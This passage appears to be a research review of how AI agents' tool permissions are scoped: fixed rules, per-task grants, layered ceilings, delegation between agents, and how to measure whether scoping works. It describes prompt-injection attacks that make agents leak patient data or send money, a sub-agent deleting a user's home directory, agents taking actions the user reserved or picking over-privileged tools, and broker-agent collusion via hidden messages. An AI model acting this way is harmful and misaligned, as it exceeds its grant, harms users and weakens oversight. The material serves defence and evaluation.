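The profile alone stopped every attack but also stopped the agent from editing source files. Joos and Pradel designed it as the first stage of a larger system, so AgentSpec's rules are a better guide to how well fixed rules could do. Much of their protection came from one rule that refused any command to run Python, which programming agents do constantly. The rules also caused about a quarter of harmless tool calls to fail.

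*Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model.

Per-task grants have trouble when a task turns out to need more tools than it first seemed to. In Noyan's example, an agent investigating a fault may seem to need only the company's ticket system, but the ticket leads it to a code repository, and it has to run the code to reproduce the fault. A revisable grant suits this task better than one fixed at the start, as it does the request to do whatever Alice's email asks.

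Making fixed rules more general may not solve the problem either. In *MetaPermit*, a model answers five standard questions about each call, such as whether the arguments match what the user asked for, and a fixed policy turns the answers into a verdict. No attack succeeded against an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. But the share of AgentDyn's everyday tasks it completed under attack fell from 61% to about 15%, and the share of its shopping tasks fell from 45% to 9%.

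### Predictability and review

Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can give different verdicts on the same facts. The *MetaPermit* experiments had a model make each of 50 decisions 20 times from identical inputs. When the model allowed or denied the call directly, it gave the same verdict in all 20 runs for only 32% of the decisions. When it answered the five questions and a fixed policy set the verdict, that figure rose to 42%. All five answers stayed the same for only 6% of the decisions, but the policy gave the same verdict for several different sets of answers.

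Per-task grants suffer less from this while a task is running, because the model writes the grant once and ordinary code applies it to every call. The same request could still get a different grant on another day. Noyan's small classifier avoids that by giving the same grant for the same words, as long as the company keeps the same model and thresholds. If the company uses an outside provider's model, an update may change its grants. Even when a classifier's answers are repeatable, they can be hard to predict for a request it has never processed.

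Experts can review fixed rules once, but when every task gets a new grant, there is time for a quick look at best. Conseca's written reasons make a quick review easier, and developers can ask the user to approve the policy before work starts. But a reason can sound sensible even when its rule allows too much, and Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that each rule matches its reason.

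Even a careful reviewer may have no single right answer to compare a grant with. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For about 30–33% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, more than one minimal set of permissions was enough, and the alternatives always allowed different operations. For Google's services, 3.2% of tasks had more than one such minimal set.

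A risk scale often cannot show which set of permissions is better. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (the addresses a program can call) and one that reaches 355. The paper sensibly recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. A company that writes fixed rules has to make the same choice only once.

### Delay

Handwritten rules take almost no time to check. Per-task grants take longer to write, and how much longer depends mainly on the model. Noyan estimates from published benchmarks that a classifier of this size needs tens to several hundred milliseconds, but did not measure it. Conseca took seconds to write a policy. Sapien's much more detailed policies took 148 seconds on Toolathlon.

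A two-minute wait hardly matters for a programming job that runs overnight, but a user waiting for a £40 refund could open the banking app in less time.

### When the task description is the attack

A fixed rule stays the same regardless of the request, while a per-task grant is only as trustworthy as the text it is based on. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) criticises systems such as Conseca because a model that writes and enforces a policy at run time is still vulnerable to injected text.

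The criticism does not fully apply to Conseca, which enforces its policies with ordinary code and does not let the policy-writing model read emails or web pages. But this separation is imperfect because the prototype trusts file names, which attackers can sometimes choose, for example by naming an attachment that the user saves. Tsai and Bagdasarian also point out that an email address could contain instructions. Giving the model more trusted context makes its policies more accurate but also gives attackers more places to hide text.

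In AgentBouncer's results, 14.1% of attacks succeeded when attackers added text to the task description, compared with 7.1% when they hid the attack in a tool or a repository. Most of the successful attacks involved an action that did not look clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive, and the added text made it sound like part of the job. Researchers have not run the equivalent test on Noyan's classifier.

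### A layered design

The two approaches fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them:

1. The organisation sets a static ceiling, which contains the most an agent may ever do.
2. For each task, a broker writes a grant beneath the ceiling.
3. While the task runs, the enforcer checks prohibited combinations against what the agent has already done.

A call goes ahead only if the ceiling and the current grant both allow it and it breaks no prohibition. Each prohibition lists properties that must not occur together, such as private data and outside communication. A call breaks a prohibition if its properties, combined with those of the agent's earlier actions, include every property on the list.

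Suppose the assistant's ceiling allows it to read email, list transactions, send email and pay up to £50. For an inbox summary, the broker grants only permission to read email. If a scammer gets a message into the task description and persuades the broker to grant everything, the ceiling still limits a payment to £50, and a prohibition can stop the assistant from emailing strangers once it has read the bank records. These layers reduce the loss, but the scammer could still get £50.

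The ceiling gives this protection only if nothing that happens during a task can raise it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) requires a new grant from the user to raise the ceiling, even for an agent with a good record, because an agent may be able to fake the evidence behind that record. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly allows an action only if both the agent's standing permissions and the current task's limits allow it.

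Fixed rules can also reduce the time and money spent on the model's judgments. In AgentBouncer, each programming task led to about 28,000 checks. The fixed profile settled 96.7% of them, and stored earlier decisions settled nearly all the rest, leaving fewer than eight for the model to judge. Joos and Pradel estimate that having the model judge every check would have taken 25 hours and cost about $13 per task, compared with 25 seconds and less than half a cent.

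But each layer adds its own mistakes, and a task succeeds only if every layer allows it. In Noyan's test, adding the ceiling to the classifier raised the share of tasks missing a permission from 21% to 23% and removed no unneeded permissions. A company that looked only at normal traffic might reasonably drop both the ceiling and the prohibitions. Noyan argues that a back-up layer should be tested by switching off the layers in front of it and measuring what it still prevents.

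Noyan recommends applying the ceiling and the classifier before the task starts, and enforcing only the prohibitions while it runs. That way, the agent never receives credentials it shouldn't use, so an attacker who gets around a run-time check can't steal them from it.

Noyan's permissions also cover whole tools, so if the classifier correctly grants external email, the agent can write to anyone. A complete version would also need limits on tool arguments, in the ceiling, the grant or both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise recommends combining roles, rules about the circumstances of each call and controls on where data may go. It warns that rules about circumstances need facts from a trustworthy source. If the only evidence of a call's purpose comes from the agent, the agent is helping to decide its own permissions.

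Parkinson and colleagues propose a layered design in which agents pay for extra access. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more, up to a limit its owner sets. It pays from a budget that refills over time. The price rises as the agent gets closer to a prohibited combination of properties, through the multiplier 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination that the agent would have. If the combination has three properties, the multiplier is 1.5 for the first and 3 for the second, and the system refuses the third outright.

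The agent can look up these prices before it acts, so it could choose a cheaper way to do the job or give back access it no longer needs. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget. They have not yet built or tested the design.

The design's treatment of prohibited combinations is useful even without the prices. If an assistant reads a confidential file and then gives up its permission to read files, the contents are still in its working text. The design therefore keeps "has read private data" on record until the system discards that text at the end of the session. But the record has no effect once the assistant has passed the contents to an unrelated agent with a separate record.

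## Brokers for teams of agents

In July 2026 a user asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory. A sub-agent, a second agent to which the first had delegated work, instead deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with access to the whole file system, which the user's request had never authorised. In teams like this, an orchestrator usually splits up the work, and its sub-agents may split it up again. At each handoff, something has to decide which permissions the receiving agent gets.

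### Passing on less authority

Under the usual rule, a sub-agent can receive at most the authority of the agent that delegated to it. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an orchestrator that has to summarise a confidential contract. The orchestrator may read and rewrite text, and send it to the user or internally. It delegates the formatting to a worker that may only rewrite the text and send it to the user. If a hidden instruction in the contract leads the worker to try to send clauses to an outside address, the enforcer blocks the call. The worker also can't get round this by creating a helper with wider access.

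Cancelling a grant cancels every grant derived from it. This matters because a worker may start a queued job after the user has called off the task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have each agent sign the permissions it passes on. Before allowing a call, their software follows the signatures from the last agent back to the original grant and checks at every step that nobody has widened or revoked the permissions.

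*Delegation Without Trust* measured the effect in 2,000 random simulated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent that had inherited a broad credential could perform all 8,100, compared with an average of 1.5 when a broker narrowed the credential. The low average mostly reflects how small the simulated subtasks were, and both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The paper's more useful finding is that three common toolkits for building agent teams (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) have no built-in limits of this kind. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that narrowing authority at each handoff is still an idea shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

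### Two harmless grants

Suppose a clinic asks its agents to publish last month's average waiting time. The orchestrator uses two sub-agents:

- The records agent can read patients' records and send messages to its teammates.
- The publishing agent can read those messages and post on the clinic's public website.

Neither agent can publish a patient's history alone. But a line planted in one record could cause the records agent to include that patient's history in its message to the publishing agent, which might then post it. Each agent would have made only calls that its grant allows.

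Narrowing doesn't prevent this. The orchestrator needs both permissions to hand them out, so each sub-agent has less authority than the orchestrator, but together the sub-agents have all of it.

The clinic could stop the agents from exchanging messages, but then they couldn't do the task. It could keep one record for the whole team and forbid posting once any member has read patient data, but that would also stop the team from posting the average waiting time. Or it could label the message as patient data and let only a trusted program remove the label. The program could calculate the average and pass on only that number, which can't contain a medical history. This seems the best of the three, though somebody has to write such a program for each kind of fact the clinic wants to publish.

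Labels fail when no single piece of data is sensitive. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), each agent held a harmless-looking table. For example, one table matched customer numbers to names and another matched them to products. Anyone who could question both agents could work out what a named person had bought. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, concludes that checks on individual steps handle this kind of leak worst.

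According to *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), an earlier study called AgentLeak found that checking only a team's final output missed 41.7% of violations, because information also leaked through messages between agents and through shared memory.

Leaks to public destinations are especially difficult to stop. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and length of messages cannot stop an agent from leaking a secret to a public place where it is allowed to post, because the monitor must treat a harmless post the same as one that contains the secret. In their test with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs to nine, all in a code-review task where the agent's comments were public. In a separate test, a monitor that searched messages for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

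### Bounded Agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, combines narrowing with a shared record of what the team has done. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the kinds of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it must not complete (X). When an agent with scope 1 hands work to an agent whose role has scope 2, the software gives the second agent

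(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The new agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes and must obey every prohibition in either. If the clinic's orchestrator can use the records and the website, and the publishing role covers the website and a newsletter, the publishing agent can use only the website.

The scheme also limits the damage a team can do. Each resource has a score from 0 to 1 for how much harm its misuse could cause, such as 0.14 for a calendar entry and 0.88 for a company's main database. Using a resource deducts its score from a budget, and what earlier agents in the chain have spent also counts against a sub-agent's budget. By default, the total budget also shrinks by 30% at each handoff, so a budget of 1 becomes 0.34 after three handoffs. Since neither the permitted resources nor the remaining budget can grow along the chain, no agent can access more than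 the agent that delegated to it.

To enforce rules about combinations of actions, a central gateway records the kinds of action that agents have taken during the session. If the policy forbids combining reading private data with sending something outside, the gateway refuses whichever comes second, even if a different agent attempts it. Some leaks take more steps, such as when one agent reads a confidential file and copies it into a shared document, and another sends the document to a colleague. The policy may have to allow each pair of those actions, so it can also forbid all three in that order, and the gateway then refuses the last one.

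This guarantees that no forbidden combination occurs, provided the list is complete and doesn't change during the session, and the gateway checks one action at a time. The user's stated task can exempt a pair before the session starts. The clinic would need such an exemption to publish its waiting time, but the record covers only kinds of action, so the exemption would also let the clinic publish the medical history.

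### When a combination is missing

Muruaga tested the policy on two benchmarks by supplying the attacker's call and checking whether the software blocked it. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Benchmark and attack | No defence | Full list | Incomplete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy | 100% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
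| Agent Security Bench, disruptive | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On InjecAgent, the incomplete list was missing only one forbidden pair. The gateway allows any combination that isn't on the list, so a single omission can remove much of the protection. Many of the direct-harm attacks succeeded even with the full list because they needed only one permitted action. On Agent Security Bench, the gateway failed to block two kinds of tool for exporting data because the software had classified them as writing data, not sending it outside. Even a complete list therefore depends on correct descriptions of the tools.

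Muruaga also simulated a hijacked agent on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one. Attacks that sent data or money out had succeeded 75–100% of the time without a defence, and none succeeded with the defence in place. Overall, 18 of the 609 attacks succeeded. In 14 of these, the attacker wanted the same kind of action as the user, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files, which the policy allowed because it had no rule against reading and then deleting.

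The protection reduced the share of tasks that agents completed under attack by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions.

### The comparison with Progent

On AgentDojo, Muruaga compared Bounded Agents with Progent, whose solver detects expansions of a grant. Both used the same model, and Progent had handwritten policies. No attack succeeded against either system. Under attack, agents completed 59.7% of banking tasks with Progent and 58.8% with Bounded Agents. For workspace tasks, the figures were 88.5% and 86.7%. The weighted difference was 1.6 points in Progent's favour, within the two-point margin Muruaga had set in advance for calling the systems equivalent.

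The comparison used an older version of Progent, without the solver, and ran each set of tasks only twice with it. A bigger limitation is that AgentDojo tests one agent at a time. The result suggests that Bounded Agents reduces utility about as much as Progent does for a single agent, but the comparison doesn't test how Bounded Agents handles handoffs, which is the main reason to use it.

The handoff tests use 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps. The software gave the expected verdict in all of them, but Muruaga wrote the scenarios, so they mainly check that the code follows the design. Muruaga also designed 24 attack variants, and the system blocked all but one. The attack that succeeded was split across two sessions. Each session starts with an empty record, so the clinic's records agent could save a patient's history to a shared file on Monday and the publishing agent could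 post it on Tuesday.

### One agent with several roles

A company can avoid some handoffs by letting a single agent take on roles as it needs them. That is how Skilder, the catalogue of company roles described earlier, works. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* compares it with a flat list, which shows one agent every tool from the start, and with a team of specialists under a coordinator. The study used 13 customer-service and administration tasks and six models, with ten runs per model on ten of the tasks and five on the other three. These are the shares of runs that passed:

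| Type of task | Flat list | Specialist team | Skilder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding forbidden or premature actions (4 tasks) | 31.3% | 96.7% | 90.4% |
| Following a company's refund policy (3 tasks) | 68.9% | 33.3% | 68.9% |
| Moving between roles (2 tasks) | 75.0% | 69.2% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary support work (4 tasks) | 95.4% | 87.9% | 82.5% |

The first row somewhat understates the flat list's performance. The list failed every run of one task because it included administrator tools, even though the agent behaved safely in 35 of 60 runs. If only behaviour counted, its score would be about 46%. Exposing the tools still had consequences, since agents with the flat list carried out a destructive call in 23 runs when a user falsely claimed that a manager had approved some deletions.

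The specialist team did so in three runs when the coordinator could call on every specialist, and in none when the researchers removed the administrator. Skilder did not do so in any run. So the team's good score in the table depended on someone limiting its members to suit the user, much as Skilder limits the available roles.

The refund tasks show the effect of enforcement more clearly. The policy required the agent to offer two alternatives before paying a refund. Without enforcement, agents paid too early in 9 of 30 runs with the flat list, 18 with the team and 5 with Skilder. When software enforced the order, agents never paid too early with the flat list or Skilder. The researchers did not test enforcement with the team. With enforcement, agents completed the whole task in 27 runs with the flat list and 24 with Skilder, so a simple gateway did at least as well as Skilder on this task.

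Skilder's results also depend heavily on the model. On the ten tasks outside the refund-policy group, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 passed all 100 runs, while Qwen 3.5 passed 53, often because it did not complete the steps for learning a role. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes treated the company's instructions for a role as a prompt injection and told the customer so.

The catalogue had only 15 tools in four roles, and both the tools and the permission layer were simulated. The three set-ups also instructed the models differently, which could explain part of the differences in results. All four authors work at Skilder, and the paper has no separate conflict-of-interest statement. They do report results unflattering to the product, but someone without a stake in it should repeat the study.

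### Planning, review and action

Customer-service roles divide work by subject, but Drexler argues in *The Open Agency Model* for dividing it by function. He contrasts a single agent that forms and carries out its own plans with an "open agency", in which several models propose plans, other models criticise them, and people choose with the help of those assessments. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines, while others monitor the results.

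The main advantage is that a model must output its plan in a form other components can read and act on, so reviewers can read it too and reject it if it is poorly explained. Mistakes should also do less harm, because each agent has a limited task and people can revise the plan between steps. This doesn't require weak models, because Drexler describes roles rather than systems, and one very capable model could in principle fill all of them.

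One reader of the essay doubted that such an agency would be fast enough, and pointed out that even well-meaning components would be under pressure to obtain larger budgets. Another defended the design but estimated that cross-checking plans with many models would take 10–20 times as much hardware. Drexler concedes that a single agent may be better for narrow tasks that require fast decisions, such as driving.

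A broker fits between the agent that reviews a plan and the agent that carries it out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a similar division of work in current software. A planner, which may need no tools, writes the steps before any agent reads untrusted data. A verifier checks the steps, preferably with a different model or prompt so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. The executor then receives only the tool for the current step. For example, an executor that has to calculate a total and email it cannot send anything while it is calculating.

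For the clinic, the verifier could detect that the plan takes text from patients' records and ends with a public post. A broker that looks at each grant separately would miss this. The verifier could require the program that releases only the average, and the broker could then give the publishing agent access only to that program's output. But a fixed plan doesn't make the data safe. As Del Rosario and colleagues acknowledge, a planted message can still end up in an email that the agent sends as part of the plan.

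### One broker or many

A team can share one central broker, or each agent can have its own. Researchers have tested only some of the differences:

| Issue | One central broker | One broker per agent | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure or takeover | Affects the whole team | Affects one agent, but there are more brokers to protect | No |
| Delay | Agents may have to queue | Checks can run in parallel unless they need a shared record | Only the time for a single check |
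| Shared errors | One bad grant can affect every agent | Errors may differ, or repeat if the brokers use the same model | Partly |
| Collusion with an agent | The broker could help any agent | The broker could help its own agent | No |

Suppose a team has ten agents and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any given broker, independently of the others. With one central broker, the attacker has a 1% chance of controlling all ten agents' grants. With ten brokers, one per agent, the chance of the attacker taking over at least one is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but taking over all ten is extremely unlikely. The average number of exposed agents is the same, so the choice depends on whether a company is more worried about a rare, large breach or more frequent, smaller ones.

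Nobody has tested what happens when attackers take over the broker, because the experiments assume that they can't. *Delegation Without Trust* reports that its broker rejected 200,000 forged tokens, but that shows only that outsiders couldn't imitate it. A broker can also fail by going offline. Muruaga's gateway refuses every action if it can't reach its log, which is safe but stops the whole team.

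The checks take very little time. Muruaga's system, the slowest of the three with published timings, finished 99% of its checks within 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle laptop. The timings for all three exclude sending requests over a network and waiting for a model to write a grant, and none comes from a comparison of central and separate brokers.

The risk of dangerous combinations is a reason to keep a central record. If the clinic's two agents act at the same moment under separate brokers, one broker could allow the reading and the other the posting, because neither has a record of the other call. To prevent this, both brokers would have to check the same record before every call, which brings back a central component.

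Tran-Truong and colleagues partly tested the effect of shared errors. They kept their monitor unchanged and added one outside address to the orchestrator's original grant, as a developer might for convenience. Successful attacks rose from zero to 30 out of 45. Separate brokers might not all make the same mistake, but no experiment has compared them.

Xu and colleagues come closest to comparing central and distributed control. They gave teams 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions, for example by asking for payments to be prepared but not sent. There were no attackers. With no added protection, a single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks, whichever model it used. Teams did so in 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. The user's restriction most often got lost at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task.

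They then tried two remedies. In the central version, a separate model wrote a policy from the user's original request, and software checked every call against it. In the distributed version, each agent passed the policy on and could only narrow it:

| Effect | Central policy | Policy passed along the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved actions | Reduced | Eliminated |
| Required calls blocked | Up to 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
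| Largest change in tasks completed | 4.5 points | 36.3 points |
| Extra tokens | 6.6–19.3% | 16.2–42.0% |

The agents in the chain could not foresee what later agents would need, so they removed too many permissions. These errors compound. If each agent keeps a necessary permission 90% of the time, the permission remains after three handoffs only 73% of the time.

This is good evidence for keeping the user's original limits in one place, at least when nobody is attacking. It is weaker evidence against separate brokers, because the agents did the narrowing themselves. The central policy was also the same for every agent, which the CapScope tests with a shared grant showed is risky under attack. A central broker that issues a separate grant to each agent could reduce that risk while keeping the user's limits in one place.

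Collusion between a broker and an agent would defeat any of these designs. A broker built on a language model might deliberately grant too much access because it shares a goal with the agent, or because the agent has hidden a message in its request. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested sub-agents that secretly passed data to each other through shared memory, but their monitor was ordinary code that they assumed was trustworthy. Xu and colleagues excluded collusion altogether. Until someone tests this kind of collusion, the safest protection is probably a fixed limit on access that neither the broker nor the agent can raise.

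## What evidence would show that scoping works

Collusion is not the only gap in the evidence, because many of the tests that researchers have run on brokers measure something other than safety. Scoping, which means limiting an agent's permissions to those a task needs, can "work" in four senses:

1. Grants are smaller.
2. Grants fit the task, so they include what it needs and little else.
3. Attacks and accidents do less harm.
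4. The benefit lasts against attackers who know the design.

Counting permissions is enough to measure how much access a broker grants. To check whether that access fits the task, someone has to work out what each task needs. Researchers can measure whether scoping reduces harm only by running agents with and without the limits. Whether the benefit lasts depends on what attackers do after their first attempt fails.

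Suppose a broker cuts the assistant's tools from four to two for the inbox summary, but the assistant can still read email and send money. A thief can steal as much as before, even though the assistant has fewer tools.

### AgentWarden's smaller tool lists

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes AgentWarden, a broker for the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw. OpenClaw gives every session at least 15 tools, including one that runs any shell command. A small model reads the user's first message and sorts the task into one of six types, such as summarising or web research. AgentWarden tells the agent about only the tools for that type and blocks the rest. It also checks every call and always refuses calls to certain tools, including the one for shell commands. For summarising tasks, it cut the list from 15 tools to four.

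On AgentDojo, however, the attack success rate fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%. With 949 attacks, a difference of 1.4 points is about one standard error if the two sets of runs are independent, so it could easily be chance. Utility without attacks fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. Refusing about 1% of tasks at random would have lowered utility by the same amount and attack success by almost as much, to 89.3%.

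The 73% reduction and the attack results come from different tasks and tools. They show that a broker can greatly shorten a tool list in one setting and stop almost no attacks in another, but not what a 73% cut would have achieved on AgentDojo. Sidik and Rokach explain that AgentDojo plants its attacks in the text that tools return, while AgentWarden governs tool calls. This only partly explains why so few attacks were stopped, because most of them still have to end in a tool call, such as a bank transfer, that a broker could refuse. AgentWarden's strictest rules target shell commands and new sub-agents, and an attacker can steal from AgentDojo's simulated bank without using either.

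In a separate test of 100 hostile tasks, Sidik and Rokach count 92 as neutralised. The broker blocked 38 of these and the model refused the other 54, so the 92% describes the broker and the model together. The split changes with the model. In two later tests of eight hostile tasks each, Google's Gemma 4 refused three and the broker blocked five, while a DeepSeek model refused seven and the broker blocked one.

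AgentWarden can also learn by trial and error which tools to grant. Its training rewards completed tasks and penalises unused tools and calls that the software blocked. In a test of 100 tasks, the learned policy granted an average of 4.5 tools per task, compared with 5.8 under fixed rules. Agents used about one tool per task in both cases, so the ratio of tools used to tools granted was 28% higher with the learned policy.

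That result concerns only the size of the grants, and it did not carry over to production testing, where both saved versions of the policy granted only memory search for every type of task. An agent with only that tool cannot read or edit files. AgentWarden detects this failure and falls back to fixed rules. Sidik and Rokach attribute the failure to training that maximised the ratio in a simulation where the agent always used a set share of whatever tools it had.

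### Measures of size and fit

The ratio of tools used to tools granted is also flawed because it counts every use as good. If the refund assistant has all four tools and only reads the inbox, it scores 1/4. If a planted email then gets it to list the bank transactions and send money to a thief, its score rises to 3/4.

Noyan's office study measures exposure removed, which does not depend on what the agent does, but a broker that grants nothing scores 100%. Over-grant and under-grant rates are better measures because they compare what the broker grants with what the task needs. A study has to report both, since a broker can improve either rate by making the other worse.

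In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured both for several defences on AgentDojo. They started from the benchmark's own solution to each task and generated calls that the task did not need, for example by changing the tool, recipient or amount. Then they checked whether each defence would allow each call, without running an agent. They weighted each unneeded call by the harm it could do, from 1 for reading the wrong file to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people.

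A list that granted exactly the right tools for every task still allowed 35.5% of the unneeded calls, weighted by harm, because it did not limit details such as the recipient. The list would get a perfect score in a study that checked only which tools were granted.

The table gives results for Progent and three other defences, with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions. Permission Assistant judges each call against the user's request, CaMeL tracks where each value came from, and AC4A writes one policy at the start.

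| Defence | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Needed calls allowed | Tasks with every needed call allowed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 82 of 92 | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 37 of 92 | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 70 of 92 | 0 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 47 of 92 | −35.1 points |

Progent and AC4A allowed almost the same amount of unneeded access, but agents completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. A defence can also look more usable than it is if we measure only the share of needed calls it allows, because one refusal can ruin a whole task. If a task needs four calls and a defence allows each with 90% probability, independently of the others, the agent gets all four only 66% of the time.

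Sharma and colleagues also tested Progent without its updates. Without them, unneeded access rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of needed calls allowed barely changed. This is good evidence that revising a grant can make it fit better, but not that the better fit prevented any harm.

The exact ranking of the four defences is less certain. AC4A's figure for unneeded access ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% over three runs with identical inputs. AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of the labels that mark a call as needed or unneeded. The rest come from Sharma and colleagues' rules, which count a call as unneeded if it reaches the user's goal by an unexpected route.

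Even perfect labels would not always identify a single best grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* gives the example of editing a message in Microsoft Teams. One permission that allows this covers 6 operations and another covers 265, but neither contains the other, so both count as minimal. Six recent models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but chose the one with the fewest operations in only 74.1%. Evaluations that report an over-grant rate should therefore also report how much each grant lets an agent reach.

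### Attack success depends on the model

An attack that needs a forbidden tool call succeeds only if the agent attempts the call and the grant allows it. The attack success rate is therefore

attack success rate = share of attacks the agent attempts × share of those attempts the grant allows.

Suppose a broker allows half of the attacks that a model attempts. If an older model attempts 40% of the attacks in a test, the attack success rate is 20%. If a newer model attempts 2%, the rate is 1%. The broker is the same in both cases, but a paper that tested only the newer model could make the broker look very good.

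Some attacks used to test defences now fail even against undefended agents, so a low success rate does not by itself show that scoping works. Kodathala's banking trial had no successful attacks even without a defence, and Sharma and colleagues report that AgentDojo's standard attack failed against their undefended agent. Ma and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. They call low rates on fixed attacks "cheaply earned", because any defence added to such a model inherits the low rate.

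Zero successes in a small test also prove less than they seem to. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of no successes in 20 trials is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

After 0 successes in 20 trials, a true rate of about 14%, or one attack in seven, is therefore still possible at 95% confidence. The same formula gives these limits for other sizes of test:

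| Trials without a success | Highest true rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. AgentWarden's later tests used eight trials, which is too few to rule out much.

Comparing two designs takes even more trials. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 1% from one of 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 770 independent trials of each design. Twenty attacks on five tasks give less information than 20 attacks on different tasks, because one mistake in a grant can affect every attack on that task. Sharma and colleagues account for this by calculating their margins of error with the whole task, rather than each call, as the unit.

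### Completed tasks and correct refusals

Utility can also mislead because it usually measures whether the agent reached the right result, not whether it used more access than it needed. For example, an assistant that unnecessarily reads the user's medical records before refunding Sam would still count as having completed the task.

*SudoBench* (2026) pairs each authorised request with an unauthorised twin. A model passes only if it carries out the first and refuses the second, so a model that always agrees or always refuses fails every pair. Without information about who had authorised what, the two requests looked identical. On average, models carried out both in 55.2% of pairs, carried out neither in 34.4% and passed 5.8%. Adding information about permissions raised the average score on confused-deputy cases from 4.9% to 51.8%. The models still failed nearly half of those cases, which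 is a reason to have an enforcer make the final check.

### How agents use the permissions they have

Scoping can reduce harm only if agents would otherwise misuse the permissions it removes. Three benchmarks test how agents behave with permissions they could misuse or don't need.

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used GrantBox to test agents under attack. They connected the agents to 122 real tools for jobs such as managing cloud computers, databases and email. They wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones to plant in the content the agents read. Four models were each tested on 500 combinations of these requests in each of two modes. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded when agents chose each step as they went, and 79.05% succeeded when agents planned the whole task first.

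Planning lowered the attack success rate for Gemini 3 Flash from 94.6% to 74.6% but raised it slightly for DeepSeek-v3, from 85.8% to 87.8%. The researchers designed the attacks to sound plausible and tested the models without a broker or any other defence. The high rates show that these models would use dangerous permissions for an attacker, but not how much granting fewer permissions would help. To estimate that, researchers would have to count the attacks that needed permissions that the user's own task did not require.

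Agents also choose powerful tools when nobody is attacking. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three that are more powerful, and any of the six can do the job. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent can use the normal HR system or write directly to the staff database. Each ordinary tool returns a temporary error on first use. The benchmark counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

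Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors caused much of this behavior. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour on another benchmark fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better and lowered that rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0%.

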